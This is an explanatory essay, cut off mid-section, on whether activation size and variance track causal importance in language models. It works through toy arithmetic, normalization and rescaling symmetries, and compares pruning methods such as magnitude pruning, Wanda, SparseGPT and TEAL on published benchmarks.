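# Is activation magnitude a misleading guide to what matters inside neural networks?

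## What activation size is and what it is used to judge

Activation magnitude is the size of the numbers, called activations, that a neural network computes while it processes an input. A large language model computes thousands of them at every layer for each word it reads. Engineers who want to shrink such a model, and researchers who want to understand or monitor it, need to know which activations its behaviour depends on. Measuring their size is faster than altering them one at a time and watching the result, so many common methods treat the large activations, or the directions along which activations vary most, as the important ones.

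### Activations and directions

Nearly all current language models are transformers, which split text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keep a vector, or list of numbers, for each token. Each layer computes an update from these vectors and adds it back, so a token's vector at any depth is its starting vector plus everything the layers have added so far. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this running sum the residual stream and describes it as a communication channel that does no processing itself but lets layers pass information to one another. The stream holds hundreds of numbers per token in a small model and can hold tens of thousands in a large one. What one layer adds stays in the stream unless a later layer cancels it.

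An activation is any number, or vector of numbers, that a network computes at one point for one input. The outputs of neurons, the single units inside a layer, are activations, and so is the residual stream. Suppose the residual stream had only three coordinates and its activation at the first token of a text were (12, 3, 4). The usual measure of its overall size is the norm, or length of the vector, which here is √(12² + 3² + 4²) = 13.

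A direction is a vector of length 1 in the same space. The activation's component along a direction is the sum of its coordinates, each multiplied by the matching entry of the direction. Along (0, 0.6, 0.8), the component is 0 × 12 + 0.6 × 3 + 0.8 × 4 = 5. Each single coordinate is also a component. For example, the first coordinate, 12, is the component along (1, 0, 0).

Researchers work with directions because the individual coordinates of the residual stream have no special status in principle. Elhage and colleagues note that rotating the stream, together with every matrix that reads from it or writes to it, would leave the model's behavior unchanged. In *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) give an example with two features, meaning properties of the input that the network encodes, each on its own neuron. After a 45-degree rotation, both neurons respond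 to both features, so someone inspecting one neuron at a time would no longer see the features separately, even though they are as easy to separate as before and no information has been lost. Similarly, in the three-number example, the component of 5 is larger than either the 3 or the 4 that produce it, but it is not in the list of coordinates.

### Variance and principal components

A single activation has a size, but variance can only be measured across several inputs. Suppose the text has four tokens, with the activations (12, 3, 4), (12, −3, −4), (12, 0.8, −0.6) and (12, −0.8, 0.6). Their mean is (12, 0, 0). The variance along a direction is the average squared distance from the mean, measured along that direction. The four tokens lie at 5, −5, 0 and 0 along (0, 0.6, 0.8), so the variance is 12.5. They lie at 0, 0, 1 and −1 along the perpendicular direction (0, 0.8, −0.6), so the variance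 is 0.5. The variance along the first coordinate is 0 because all four tokens have the value 12 there.

Principal component analysis (PCA) finds such directions from the data. The first principal component, PC1, is the direction with the most variance, and each later component has the most variance among the directions perpendicular to all earlier ones. Here PC1 is (0, 0.6, 0.8), with 96% of the total variance of 13. PC2 is (0, 0.8, −0.6), with the other 4%, and the first coordinate comes last with none. This order depends on subtracting the mean first, because otherwise the first coordinate, which is always 12, would come first.

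*Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes how Jeffrey Elman used the method as early as 1991 to follow the internal states of a small recurrent network as it processed a sentence word by word. Researchers often summarize the result with one number for how concentrated the variance is. *Function Lives Where Variance Doesn't* (Quemy, 2026) uses two such measures. The first is the smallest number of principal components that together hold 90% of the variance, which is 1 in the example. The second is the participation ratio, which is the square of the summed variances divided by the sum of their squares. It equals 1 when a single direction carries all the variance, and the number of dimensions when all directions share it equally. For the four tokens it is 1.08.

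### Three senses of magnitude

"Large" can refer to a weight, to an activation, or to the variance along a direction. A weight is a number that the network learned in training and that multiplies an activation. Suppose the rest of the toy network does nothing but form a weighted sum of the three coordinates, with weights 0.5, 2.2 and −0.4. Its outputs for the four tokens are then 11, 1, 8 and 4. Each sense of magnitude puts a different coordinate first:

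| | First coordinate | Second coordinate | Third coordinate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size of the weight | 0.5 | **2.2** | 0.4 |
| Size of the activation, first token | **12** | 3 | 4 |
| Variance over the four tokens | 0 | 4.82 | **8.18** |

These quantities also differ in what they describe. The weight is the same for every input. The activation size describes one token, unless it is averaged over many. The variance describes a collection of texts, and a different collection may give a different ranking. *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) points out that if the chosen texts do not bring out a behaviour, the parts responsible for it will activate weakly and come out low in any ranking by activation.

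### What it means for a part to matter

Here, a part of a network matters if the output changes when that part is altered and the rest of the computation runs. This change is the part's causal effect. Barez and colleagues write it as some measure of performance on the ordinary run minus the same measure on a run where other values replace the part's activation. The rest of the network has to run because later layers may amplify or cancel the alteration.

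Such evidence is stronger than evidence that information is present. Shi and colleagues grade claims about a feature on six levels. At the lowest level, an activation statistically encodes the feature, so a suitable decoder can predict the feature from the activation better than chance. Only the fifth level requires that intervening on the feature changes behaviour through the pathway the researcher proposed.

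The most common intervention is ablation, which replaces a part's value with zero, its average, or its value on another input. The choice of replacement can determine whether the part appears to matter. In the toy network, setting the first coordinate to zero lowers the output by 6 on every token. On the first token, that is nearly as large as the effect of zeroing the second coordinate (6.6) and far larger than that of zeroing the third (1.6). Setting the first coordinate to its average changes nothing, because it is always 12. Zero ablation tests whether the output depends on the value being present, while average ablation tests whether it depends on how the value varies between inputs. Using a value from another input, which researchers call patching, tests the effect of one particular difference. For example, replacing the second coordinate's value on the first token, 3, with its value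 on the second token, −3, lowers the first output from 11 to −2.2.

### Two questions about importance

The importance of a direction can mean how much the output depends on the variation that normally occurs along it, or how much the output would change per unit of push along it, which is the direction's sensitivity. Two directions can rank in opposite orders on these two measures.

*Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* (Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues, 2017) explains the difference with two investments. After ten years, one returns $1.05 for each dollar and the other returns $10, so an investor with a spare dollar should choose the second. But if the investor had put $100,000 into the first and $1,000 into the second, the first would supply $105,000 of the final capital and the second $10,000. Both rankings are valid, because the return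 per dollar shows where a change would have the most effect, while the contribution shows where the existing total came from.

The principal components of the toy network behave in the same way. A push of one unit along PC1 changes the output by 1, and the same push along PC2 changes it by 2, so the output is more sensitive to PC2. But the activations normally vary by 5 units either way along PC1 and only 1 unit along PC2, so ordinary variation changes the output by up to 5 along PC1 and up to 2 along PC2. Sensitivity is measured in output per unit of input and contribution in units of output, which matters when multiplying or comparing them. *Investigating the fidelity of explainable artificial intelligence methods* (2022) stresses this difference in a discussion of networks for geoscience, using the function sin(X₁) + cos(X₂) with both inputs at zero. A tiny push on X₁ changes the output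 and a tiny push on X₂ barely changes it, even though the output's entire value of 1 comes from the cosine.

Reliance and sensitivity are measured with different experiments. Ablating the variation along a direction shows how much the output relied on it over a given set of texts. To measure sensitivity, experimenters add a push of fixed size along the direction and record the response. For example, Salfati (2026), in *Variance Is Not Importance*, adds random noise along one principal component at a time, scaled to 1% of the activation's norm, and records the change in the log-probability of the next token. Quemy pairs the two experiments as converses. In a weighted sum, the sensitivity is the same for every input, but in a real network it may vary, which is why *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment* (2026), which calls it "capacity", ties it to the current activation. A sensitivity calculated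 from a gradient is reliable only for small pushes.

Which question matters depends on the purpose. Someone compressing a model for ordinary use can usually remove a direction to which the output is sensitive if activations never move along it. That same direction may matter to someone worried about unusual inputs or deliberate attacks, because an input that does move activations along it will change the output a great deal. Ancona and colleagues similarly note that an attacker needs to know the effect of tiny changes to disrupt a network with a barely altered input.

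### Perplexity and KL divergence

A language model outputs a probability for every possible next token, so experimenters need a way to measure how much this output has changed. One measure, perplexity, compares the model's predictions with real text. To calculate it, they average the negative logarithms of the probabilities the model gave to the tokens that actually came next, then exponentiate the result. A model that gives every correct token a probability of 1 in 20 has a perplexity of 20. Lower is better, and a rise after an ablation means that the model predicts text less well.

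KL divergence measures how much an intervention changes the model's output probabilities. For probabilities P before the intervention and Q after it, the divergence is the sum over all tokens of P × log(P/Q), which is zero only if nothing has changed. Suppose the correct next word keeps its probability of 0.5 while two wrong words, at 0.4 and 0.1, swap probabilities. Perplexity stays the same, but the KL divergence is 0.42 (with natural logarithms). KL divergence is therefore more sensitive to causal effects, although it does not show whether the change made the model worse.

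Some tools rebuild an activation from fewer numbers, and the result can be judged by size or by effect. Unexplained variance, which Barez and colleagues list, uses only size. It is the squared error of the rebuilt activation divided by the variance of the original. Loss recovery measures effect. Researchers put the rebuilt activation back into the network, run the rest, and measure how much of the performance that ablation would have destroyed remains.

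### Tools that rank by size

Magnitude pruning deletes the smallest weights or activations, on the assumption that removing them will barely affect the model. Outlier-preserving quantization stores most numbers with few bits but keeps the largest ones at higher precision. PCA, whether used for compression or inspection, keeps the directions with the most variance and drops the rest. Sparse autoencoders (SAEs), which rebuild activations as a sum of a few learned directions, are usually trained to reduce squared error, which increases more when they miss a direction with large variance than one with small variance. In the toy example, missing PC1 adds 12.5 to the error, while missing PC2 adds 0.5. Researchers looking for the parts behind some ability often run suitable texts through the model and record which units activate most. They have found candidate neurons for a writing style and candidate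 SAE features for reasoning this way. Zhang and colleagues call this kind of ranking "magnitude analysis". It is appealing because it needs no extra training or gradients, while causal tests normally need a new run of the model for every part. Zhang and colleagues recommend it as a first screening, followed by stricter tests, because a high activation shows that something is present, not that the output depends on it.

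In the toy network, keeping only PC1 and the average preserves 96% of the variance, but it gives the third and fourth tokens the same activation, (12, 0, 0), and the same output, 6. Their original outputs were 8 and 4. An example with three hand-picked weights can't show whether trained networks behave this way. We need evidence from trained networks about when ranking by size agrees with ranking by causal effect, what kinds of computation ranking by size misses when the two disagree, and whether any of those computations matter for safety.

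## Why size and effect can differ

When an activation changes slightly, the output changes by roughly the size of that change multiplied by how sensitive the later layers are to it. Measuring size gives only one of these two factors. A ranking by size agrees with a ranking by effect if sensitivity is about equal everywhere, or if differences in size outweigh differences in sensitivity. A network's arithmetic guarantees neither condition, although some features of architecture and training make them more likely.

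### Two activations and one output

Suppose a network's output is y = 0.01·a₁ + 5·a₂, and the two activations vary independently, with standard deviations of 10 for a₁ and 0.1 for a₂. Their variances are then 100 and 0.01. PCA would make a₁ the first principal component, with 99.99% of the total variance, and a compression tool that kept 99.9% of the variance would drop a₂.

The weights are the sensitivities here. A typical movement of a₁ changes the output by 0.01 × 10 = 0.1, and a typical movement of a₂ changes it by 5 × 0.1 = 0.5. Squaring these gives output variances of 0.01 and 0.25, so a₂ accounts for 0.25/0.26, or about 96%, of the output variance.

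In a weighted sum, a component's effect is exactly its size times the output's sensitivity to it. In a real network, that product is the first term of a series. Moving an activation a distance α along a direction v changes an output f by α times the slope of f along v, plus terms in α² and higher powers. Ablating a large component changes the activation by a large amount, so the true effect may differ considerably from the product.

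### From one output to a whole vocabulary

A language model computes a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the exponentials. To find how a change in activations affects the model's output, we need to trace its effect on the logits and then on the probabilities.

The Jacobian J of the logits with respect to the activation has one row per token and one column per coordinate of the activation. Each entry is the rate at which that token's logit changes as that coordinate changes. Moving the activation a distance α along the unit vector v changes the logits by approximately αJv.

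For the softmax step, call the logit changes dᵢ and the original probabilities pᵢ. The new probabilities are pᵢ·exp(dᵢ), divided by their sum. Putting these into the definition of KL divergence gives

KL = log Σ pᵢ·exp(dᵢ) − Σ pᵢdᵢ.

For small changes the first-order terms cancel, which leaves half the variance of the logit changes, with each token weighted by its probability. In matrix form this is ½dᵀFd, with F = diag(p) − ppᵀ. Here diag(p) has the probabilities on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, and ppᵀ holds the products pᵢpⱼ. Substituting αJv for d gives the result that *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment* derives:

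KL ≈ (α²/2)·vᵀGv, where G = JᵀFJ.

The sensitivity along v is the square root of vᵀGv, so the KL divergence is ½(size × sensitivity)². Doubling the size of the push quadruples the KL divergence.

Because of the matrix F, the effect of a push depends on how concentrated the model's output probabilities already are. Suppose only two tokens are possible and a push raises the first token's logit by 0.2. If each token has probability 0.5, the variance of the logit changes is 0.01 and the KL divergence is about 0.005. If the first token already has probability 0.99, the same push produces a divergence of about 0.0002, which is about 25 times smaller. A push that raises all logits equally has no effect, however large it is.

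If the activations vary along v with variance σ², and G is similar from one text to the next, removing that variation produces an average KL divergence of about (σ²/2)·vᵀGv. PCA ranks directions by σ² and leaves out vᵀGv. This omission matters when vᵀGv differs between directions, and in the four language models that *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment* covers, a small share of directions accounts for most of the sensitivity.

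### Rescaling an activation

The split between size and sensitivity is partly arbitrary. In the two-variable example, we could divide a₁ by 100 where the network computes it and multiply its weight by 100. The network would still compute the same function, but the share of variance that a₁ holds would fall to 50%. Dividing by 1,000 lowers it further:

| | Standard deviation of a₁ | Weight on a₁ | Share of activation variance | Share of output variance |
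|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 10 | 0.01 | 99.99% | 3.8% |
| a₁ divided by 100 | 0.1 | 1 | 50% | 3.8% |
| a₁ divided by 1,000 | 0.01 | 10 | 1% | 3.8% |

In the last row, the weight on a₁ is larger than the weight of 5 on a₂, so a ranking by sensitivity alone would put a₁ first. That ranking is wrong for the same reason as the original ranking by variance. Only the product is the same in all three rows.

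The same holds for G. If we multiply every activation h by an invertible matrix A, and the later weights undo the change, G becomes A⁻ᵀGA⁻¹ (⁻ᵀ means the inverse, transposed) and a step δ becomes Aδ. The value of δᵀGδ stays the same, but the ordinary length of δ can change.

In several places inside a transformer, activations can be rescaled without changing the output, as long as a change elsewhere compensates exactly. Yao, Li and Liu (2026) show this for attention, the mechanism that moves information between tokens, in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*. An attention head computes a query vector for one token and a key vector for another, and their dot product is a score that determines how much information passes between them. Multiplying all queries by 10 and dividing all keys by 10 leaves every score the same. Applying any invertible matrix to the queries and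 its inverse transpose to the keys also leaves the scores unchanged.

Many models also use rotary position embeddings, which rotate pairs of query and key coordinates by angles that depend on the token's position. This restricts the freedom, but each pair can still have its own scale, which is enough to change the norms of the keys, the angles between them and the order of their principal components.

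Yao and colleagues apply the argument to KeyDiff, a method that saves memory by discarding stored keys according to the angles between them. Two sets of weights that compute identical outputs can lead KeyDiff to discard different tokens. Yao and colleagues object to the geometric explanation of why KeyDiff works, but don't dispute that it works in practice. They propose comparing two keys by (k₁ − k₂)ᵀΩ(k₁ − k₂), where Ω is the average of qqᵀ over the queries q that actually occur. This equals the average squared change in attention score when one key replaces the other, and rescaling doesn't change it. It has the same form as δᵀGδ, with the sensitivity determined by the queries.

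Neurons with the ReLU activation function, which keeps positive numbers and sets negative ones to zero, can also be rescaled. We can multiply a neuron's incoming weights and bias by 100 and divide its outgoing weights by 100 without changing the network's function. This doesn't work exactly with a smooth activation function such as GELU, because its curve has a different shape at different scales. The quantization method SmoothQuant shrinks very large activations using rescaling that leaves the function unchanged.

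Park, Choe and Veitch (2023) point out in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models* that multiplying all of a language model's unembedding vectors by an invertible matrix A, and all its final activations by A⁻ᵀ, leaves every output probability the same. This is because a token's logit is the dot product of its unembedding vector and the final activation, and the two changes cancel in that product. The training objective depends only on the probabilities, so it does not favor one version's lengths and angles over another's.

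### Why size still carries some information

The residual stream allows much less rescaling than the inside of an attention head. Every layer reads from it and adds to it, so stretching one coordinate would require a matching change in every layer. Even then, the network's output would generally change, because normalization layers divide each token's vector by a measure of its overall size, and stretching one coordinate changes the divisor for all the others. We can still rotate the whole stream, with some restrictions for certain kinds of normalization, or multiply everything in it by the same factor.

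Neither operation changes the order of the principal components. Yao and colleagues' audit of common measurements lists the leading principal components among the quantities that are preserved under rotation and uniform scaling but not under general linear maps. Ranking directions in the residual stream by variance therefore describes the model itself, whereas doing the same for the keys in one head partly reflects an arbitrary choice of scale. The residual stream ranking may still be a poor guide to effect, because it leaves out G.

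Weight decay, a standard part of training, also limits the freedom to rescale. It penalizes the sum of the squared weights and so favors some scales over others. Suppose a₁ and a₂ each come from an input with a standard deviation of 1, through weights of 10 and 0.1. With its outgoing weight of 0.01, the path through a₁ has a penalty of just over 100. Two weights of 0.316 have the same product and a penalty of 0.2. On the path through a₂, the pair with the lowest penalty is two weights of 0.707. With these new weights, the activations have variances of 0.1 and 0.5, so a₂ now ranks first on both measures, with 83% of the activation variance and, as before, 96% of the output variance.

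Real networks may stop well short of this balance, since each weight is used for many inputs and training can end before a weak penalty has had its full effect. But the example shows how training can tie size to effect even when the network's function does not require it. *On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models* argues on theoretical grounds that gradient descent, the procedure that adjusts the weights, also tends towards solutions in which independent concepts lie almost at right angles. This would explain why ordinary geometry sometimes reflects meaning although the training objective does not require it.

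One could also object that the rescaled networks are imaginary, while an engineer has one trained model whose activation sizes are facts about it. Yao and colleagues accept this but reply that such facts are specific to a particular set of weights and the training run that produced it. Anyone who generalizes from them needs to show that they hold across random seeds and training runs. The objection is therefore stronger for compression, which aims to shrink one particular model, than for claims about how language models work in general.

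### What normalization does to the overall norm

Most current language models normalize the residual stream before each layer reads it. RMSNorm divides a token's vector h by its root mean square:

RMSNorm(h) = g ⊙ h / √(average of hᵢ²).

Here g holds a learned multiplier for each coordinate, and ⊙ means multiplying entry by entry. LayerNorm subtracts the average of the token's coordinates, then divides by their standard deviation, multiplies by g and adds a learned offset. Both include a tiny constant to avoid dividing by zero.

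If we double every coordinate of h, either operation gives the same result as before, so the next layer receives the same input and computes the same update. The doubling still has an effect, because the update is added to a stream that is now twice as large. For example, if the stream is (3, 4) and the update is (1, 0), the sum is (4, 4). Doubling the stream to (6, 8) makes the sum (7, 8), which points in a different direction because the update is half as large relative to the stream.

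Normalization also makes the effect of a push depend on the norm of the vector h it is added to. A push at right angles to h changes the normalized vector by an amount inversely proportional to the norm of h, so the same push has about ten times as much effect at a norm of 10 as at a norm of 100. Yao and colleagues note that the norm of the residual stream grows from layer to layer, so an activation of a given size usually has less effect in a late layer than in an early one. Comparing absolute sizes across layers can therefore mislead even when comparisons within one layer are sound.

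LayerNorm is also completely insensitive to one direction. It subtracts the average, so adding the same number to every coordinate doesn't change its output, whether that number is 1 or 1,000. Activations could have most of their variance along this direction without affecting the layers that follow. This doesn't apply to RMSNorm, which doesn't subtract the average.

### Large constants and cancellation

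An activation can be large without varying, like the first coordinate of the earlier three-coordinate network, which was 12 on every token. In a weighted sum, such a constant only adds the same amount to the output on every token, but with normalization it can also affect the scale of the other coordinates. With all multipliers set to 1, RMSNorm turns the first token's activation, (12, 3, 4), into (1.60, 0.40, 0.53). If we set the first coordinate to zero, the result is (0, 1.04, 1.39), so the other two coordinates become 2.6 times as large after normalization, even though their original values are unchanged.

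The constant coordinate helps set the scale for everything else. Ranking coordinates by variance misses this role, as does replacing the coordinate with its average, because its value doesn't change. Zero ablation and the activation's magnitude both point to the role, so magnitude is a better guide here than variance.

Large activations can also cancel. Suppose y = a₁ − a₂, with a₁ = 10s + 0.1t and a₂ = 10s − 0.1t, where s and t vary independently, each with a standard deviation of 1. The subtraction removes the shared part, 10s, and leaves y = 0.2t. PC1, the direction in which a₁ and a₂ rise and fall together, holds 99.99% of the variance but has no effect on the output.

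Ablating either activation alone would make it look vital, although removing the part they share from both would not change the output. If we replace a₁ with its average, nothing cancels the 10s in a₂, and the standard deviation of the output rises from 0.2 to about 10. The same can happen in the residual stream when a later layer subtracts what an earlier one wrote.

Two changes δ₁ and δ₂ made together produce a KL divergence equal to the sum of their separate divergences plus δ₁ᵀGδ₂. This extra term can be negative and as large in magnitude as the other two combined. We therefore can't predict the effect of removing a group of components from their individual scores, even if those are accurate causal scores.

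### Changing direction or norm by the same distance

In *Disentangling Direction and Magnitude in Transformer Representations*, Vardhan and Teja (2026) tested how much the effects of equally large changes to a vector depend on the kind of change. They altered the residual stream of Pythia-410M, a small open language model that uses LayerNorm, at all token positions in eight middle layers. They either scaled each vector up or down, keeping its direction, or rotated it towards a random perpendicular direction, keeping its norm. They chose the scaling factor and the angle so that both changes moved the vector the same distance. The vectors typically had norms between 15 and 25. At a norm of 20, a distance of 1 means scaling by 5% or rotating by about 3 degrees.

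Without any change, the model's loss (the logarithm of its perplexity) was 4.107. At a distance of 1, rotation raised the loss by 0.368 and scaling by 0.009, a ratio of 42.9. The ratio fell to 5.4 at a distance of 5 and to 1.4 at a distance of 20, where both changes had badly damaged the model. At a distance of 2, the ratio was 23.2 in this model, 56.8 in the larger Pythia-1.4B and 32.7 in OPT-1.3B, another model with LayerNorm.

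We would expect this from the algebra of normalization for small changes. Scaling leaves the next layer's input the same and affects the output only through the relative weight of later updates, while rotation changes that input directly. The difference also grew through the network. Changes of length 5 in the middle layers moved the final layer's activations by 123.8 under rotation and 38.9 under scaling.

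Norm still mattered for some purposes. Vardhan and Teja also gave Pythia-410M pairs of sentences that differed in subject–verb agreement and counted how often it assigned the higher probability to the grammatical one. At a distance of 5, scaling lowered the accuracy from 89.5% to 69.1%, while rotation lowered it only to 87.9%. Scaling therefore did more harm than rotation on this task, although it had done less harm to general prediction. The choice of output measure clearly affects which change looks more important. Vardhan and Teja suggest that the norm encodes how deep a word sits in the sentence's grammatical tree, but this explanation has much weaker support, since the correlation between the two is only 0.142, or about 2% of the variance.

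The result was different for TinyLlama-1.1B, the only model in the study that uses RMSNorm. At a distance of 2, scaling damaged its loss about five times as much as rotation did. Vardhan and Teja suspect that the type of normalization is the cause, but RMSNorm removes overall scale just as LayerNorm does, so its formula alone doesn't explain the difference. They don't report typical norms for TinyLlama. If its vectors are much shorter than Pythia's, a distance of 2 would be a far larger relative change, and scaling could shrink some vectors almost to zero. One such model is not enough to conclude that RMSNorm models in general depend more on norm than on direction.

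### A replacement for ordinary length

If ordinary length is partly arbitrary, another measure of length might track a model's behavior more closely. In 2023, Park and colleagues proposed one based on what they call the causal inner product. An inner product is a rule for multiplying two vectors that determines lengths and angles, and the ordinary one is the dot product. They wanted a rule that puts concepts that can vary independently, such as English versus French and male versus female, at right angles. Under an assumption about how words spread over such concepts, the rule is uᵀΣ⁻¹v, where Σ is the covariance matrix of the unembedding vectors over the vocabulary. The more the vocabulary varies along a direction, the shorter this rule makes a difference between two words in that direction.

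The evidence for it is mixed. Acharya, Rimal and Dhakal (2026), in *Concepts Whisper While Syntax Shouts*, used it to carry concept directions from one language to another in 17 models and four language pairs. As a control, they replaced Σ with matrices that had the same variances along random directions. Σ beat a plain alignment method in 50.3% of cases and the random matrices did so in 51.0%, so the directions in Σ gave no measurable advantage. However, the study tested transfer between languages and did not measure causal effect. *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* argues that the right angles are weak evidence that the rule captures meaning, because they appear almost everywhere, including where they should not.

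The causal inner product is also closely related to G. At the last step of the model, the Jacobian J is the matrix of unembedding vectors, so G is their covariance with each token weighted by its current probability. If all tokens were equally likely, G would equal Σ, and a step δ in the final activation would have a squared length of δᵀΣδ. (The original rule uses the inverse of Σ because it measures unembedding vectors, which transform in the opposite way to activations.) A fixed Σ therefore doesn't reflect how the probabilities, and so the sensitivities, change from one text to the next.

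In later work from the same group, *The Information Geometry of Softmax*, Park, Nief and colleagues (2026) take account of this by measuring the distance between two activations as the KL divergence between the outputs they produce. In one demonstration, they steered Gemma-3-4B towards third-person verbs. The usual method, adding a probe's direction to the activation, shifted probability to unrelated words such as "to" at intermediate steps. A method based on KL divergence moved probability directly from words like "maintain" to "maintains". Their results apply directly only to vectors that feed a softmax, such as the final activation. For activations in earlier layers, the measure also has to include the Jacobian of all the layers between them and the softmax.

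## Pruning small weights and small activations

Pruning directly tests whether a trained network's small weights and activations are unimportant. Engineers delete a chosen share of the weights or activations, called the sparsity, and measure how much worse the network performs. If two rules for choosing what to delete are compared at equal sparsity, the one that leaves the better network is the better measure of importance.

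### From the size of a weight to the damage of deleting it

Magnitude pruning of weights ranks each weight w by its absolute value |w| alone, so it needs no data.

Optimal Brain Damage, which Yann LeCun, John Denker and Sara Solla published in 1989, estimates how much deleting a weight will raise the loss, the error that training minimizes. Near the end of training, the loss is close to a minimum, so its slope is roughly zero and its curvature determines how much a small change in a weight raises it. If h is the curvature with respect to a weight w, deleting w raises the loss by about ½·h·w². Ranking weights by |w| leaves out h, which measures how sensitive the loss is to each weight.

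This estimate assumes that the other weights stay as they are. In 1992, Babak Hassibi and David Stork's Optimal Brain Surgeon adjusted them to compensate for the deletion. It uses the Hessian H, which holds the second derivatives of the loss for every pair of weights, to find the change δ that sets w to zero with the smallest increase in loss, ½δᵀHδ. That smallest increase is w²/(2[H⁻¹]), where [H⁻¹] is the diagonal entry for w in the inverse of H.

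A language model has billions of weights, and its full Hessian would have an entry for every pair of them. Current methods therefore estimate the error in the output of one layer at a time. They run calibration text through the model and record the values of each input to the layer. The norm of an input is the square root of the sum of its squared values over all the tokens. Deleting a weight w removes w times its input from the layer's output, so the squared error, summed over the tokens, is w² times the input's squared norm.

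Suppose one weight is 0.5 and reads an input with norm 1, while another is 0.1 and reads an input with norm 10:

| | Weight of 0.5, input norm 1 | Weight of 0.1, input norm 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Magnitude score, \|w\| | 0.5 | **0.1 (deleted)** |
| Weight times input norm | **0.5 (deleted)** | 1 |
| Squared error if deleted | 0.25 | 1 |

Magnitude pruning deletes the second weight, which causes four times as much squared error as deleting the first. *A Simple and Effective Pruning Approach for Large Language Models* (2023) introduced Wanda, which multiplies |w| by the input norm and so deletes the first. Wanda compares weights only with others that feed the same output, and it leaves the surviving weights unchanged. Its score is the square root of the Optimal Brain Damage estimate for the layer's squared error. Activation size improves the ranking here because the error depends on the size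 of a weight's input as well as the size of the weight.

*SparseGPT* (2023) applies the Optimal Brain Surgeon idea to the same layer error, which lets it account for correlations between inputs. Suppose two inputs both have norm 1 and their dot product over the calibration tokens is 0.9. Deleting the weight w on the first input causes a squared error of w². If we also raise the weight on the second input by 0.9w, the error falls to 0.19w², because the two inputs are so similar. Using this kind of compensation, the method removed 60% of the weights of OPT-175B and BLOOM-176B, two of the largest open models at the time, with a negligible increase in perplexity.

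### The rules compared on the same models

Kong, Subramanian and colleagues (2026), in *The Sparsity Whisperer*, pruned the Llama 2 and Llama 3.1 models with each rule, without retraining. They calibrated on 128 passages of Wikipedia text and measured perplexity on other Wikipedia text. Whisper is their variant of SparseGPT.

| | Llama 2 7B, 50% | Llama 2 7B, 65% | Llama 3.1 8B, 50% | Llama 3.1 8B, 65% | Llama 3.1 405B, 50% | Llama 3.1 405B, 65% |
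|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unpruned | 5.12 | 5.12 | 5.84 | 5.84 | 1.34 | 1.34 |
| Magnitude | 14.89 | 37,000 | 150.9 | 34,000 | 40.27 | 11,000 |
| Wanda | 6.31 | 18.81 | 8.76 | 36.48 | 2.75 | 5.64 |
| SparseGPT | 6.09 | 10.64 | 7.80 | 14.51 | 2.59 | 4.86 |
| Whisper | 6.04 | 9.46 | 7.64 | 13.07 | 2.57 | 4.68 |

Most of the improvement at 50% sparsity comes from the input norm, and compensation adds little, but compensation matters much more at 65%. At that sparsity, magnitude pruning leaves Llama 2 7B with a perplexity of about 37,000, which is worse than guessing uniformly among the 32,000 tokens in its vocabulary.

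Magnitude pruning harms some models much more than others, and the harm grows with sparsity. At 50% sparsity, it raised the perplexity of Llama 2 13B from 4.57 to 6.37, but raised that of the larger Llama 3.1 405B from 1.34 to 40.27. *Prune Gradually, Adapt Sparsely* (2026) reports results for a model with an unpruned perplexity of 4.88. Magnitude pruning raised this to 6.82 at 50% sparsity, 11.82 at 60% and 218 at 70%, while SparseGPT raised it to 6.02, 8.25 and 19.65 at the same sparsities.

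The perplexities in the table favor the calibrated rules somewhat, because the calibration text and the test text came from the same source. Kong and colleagues also averaged scores on six benchmarks of knowledge and reasoning. At 50% sparsity, the average for Llama 2 7B fell from 53.2 to 45.3 with magnitude pruning, 47.4 with Wanda and 48.4 with SparseGPT, so the rules differed less on the benchmarks than in perplexity. The gap remained large for Llama 3.1 8B, whose average fell from 61.5 to 38.7, 50.8 and 53.2, in the same order.

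The choice of calibration text also affects which weights pruning removes. In *Rethinking Calibration for High-Sparsity LLM Pruning* (2026), SparseGPT at 60% sparsity retained 65.3% of a model's capabilities with one set of mathematical texts and 75.8% with a set chosen to cover more abilities. With the same two sets, Wanda retained 57.9% and 62.5%. At 30% sparsity, both methods retained at least 96% with either set.

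An input's norm includes its average value, so an input that is large but constant gets a high score. Kong and colleagues tested a version of Wanda, called Wisp, that replaces the norm with the typical difference between the input's values on two tokens, which is equivalent to using the standard deviation. On Llama 2 7B at 65% sparsity, Wisp lowered perplexity from 18.81 to 14.61.

They applied this change only to the "up" and "gate" matrices, which each feed-forward layer uses to read from the residual stream. The new score did slightly worse than the norm on the "down" matrix, which writes the result back. So variance is a better guide than size in only some parts of a transformer. Kong and colleagues developed the score because some neurons are unusually hard to prune even though neither their weights nor their activations are especially large. These neurons give very different outputs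 for similar inputs.

All these calibrated rules estimate damage to a layer's output, which is only a proxy for damage to the model's output. Errors of the same size in two layers can affect the model's output very differently, and in some language models, removing a single "super weight" ruins the generated text.

### Skipping small activations

Activation sparsity keeps all the weights but skips some of them for each token. A layer computes Wx by adding up the columns of the weight matrix W, each multiplied by the matching entry of the input vector x. If an entry is zero, the computer doesn't need to load its column from memory, which saves time.

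Liu, Ponnusamy and colleagues (2024), in *Training-Free Activation Sparsity in Large Language Models*, set small entries to zero with a method called TEAL. For each matrix, TEAL fixes a threshold in advance from ordinary text and removes every entry whose absolute value falls below it. The results for perplexity on Wikipedia text were:

| Sparsity | Llama-2-7B | Llama-2-70B | Llama-3-8B | Llama-3-70B | Mistral-7B |
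|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 5.07 | 3.12 | 5.87 | 2.93 | 4.92 |
| 25% | 5.09 | 3.13 | 5.94 | 3.02 | 5.01 |
| 40% | 5.22 | 3.25 | 6.21 | 3.52 | 5.13 |
| 50% | 5.43 | 3.50 | 6.67 | 4.30 | 5.31 |
| 65% | 6.62 | 4.28 | 9.06 | 6.29 | 6.23 |

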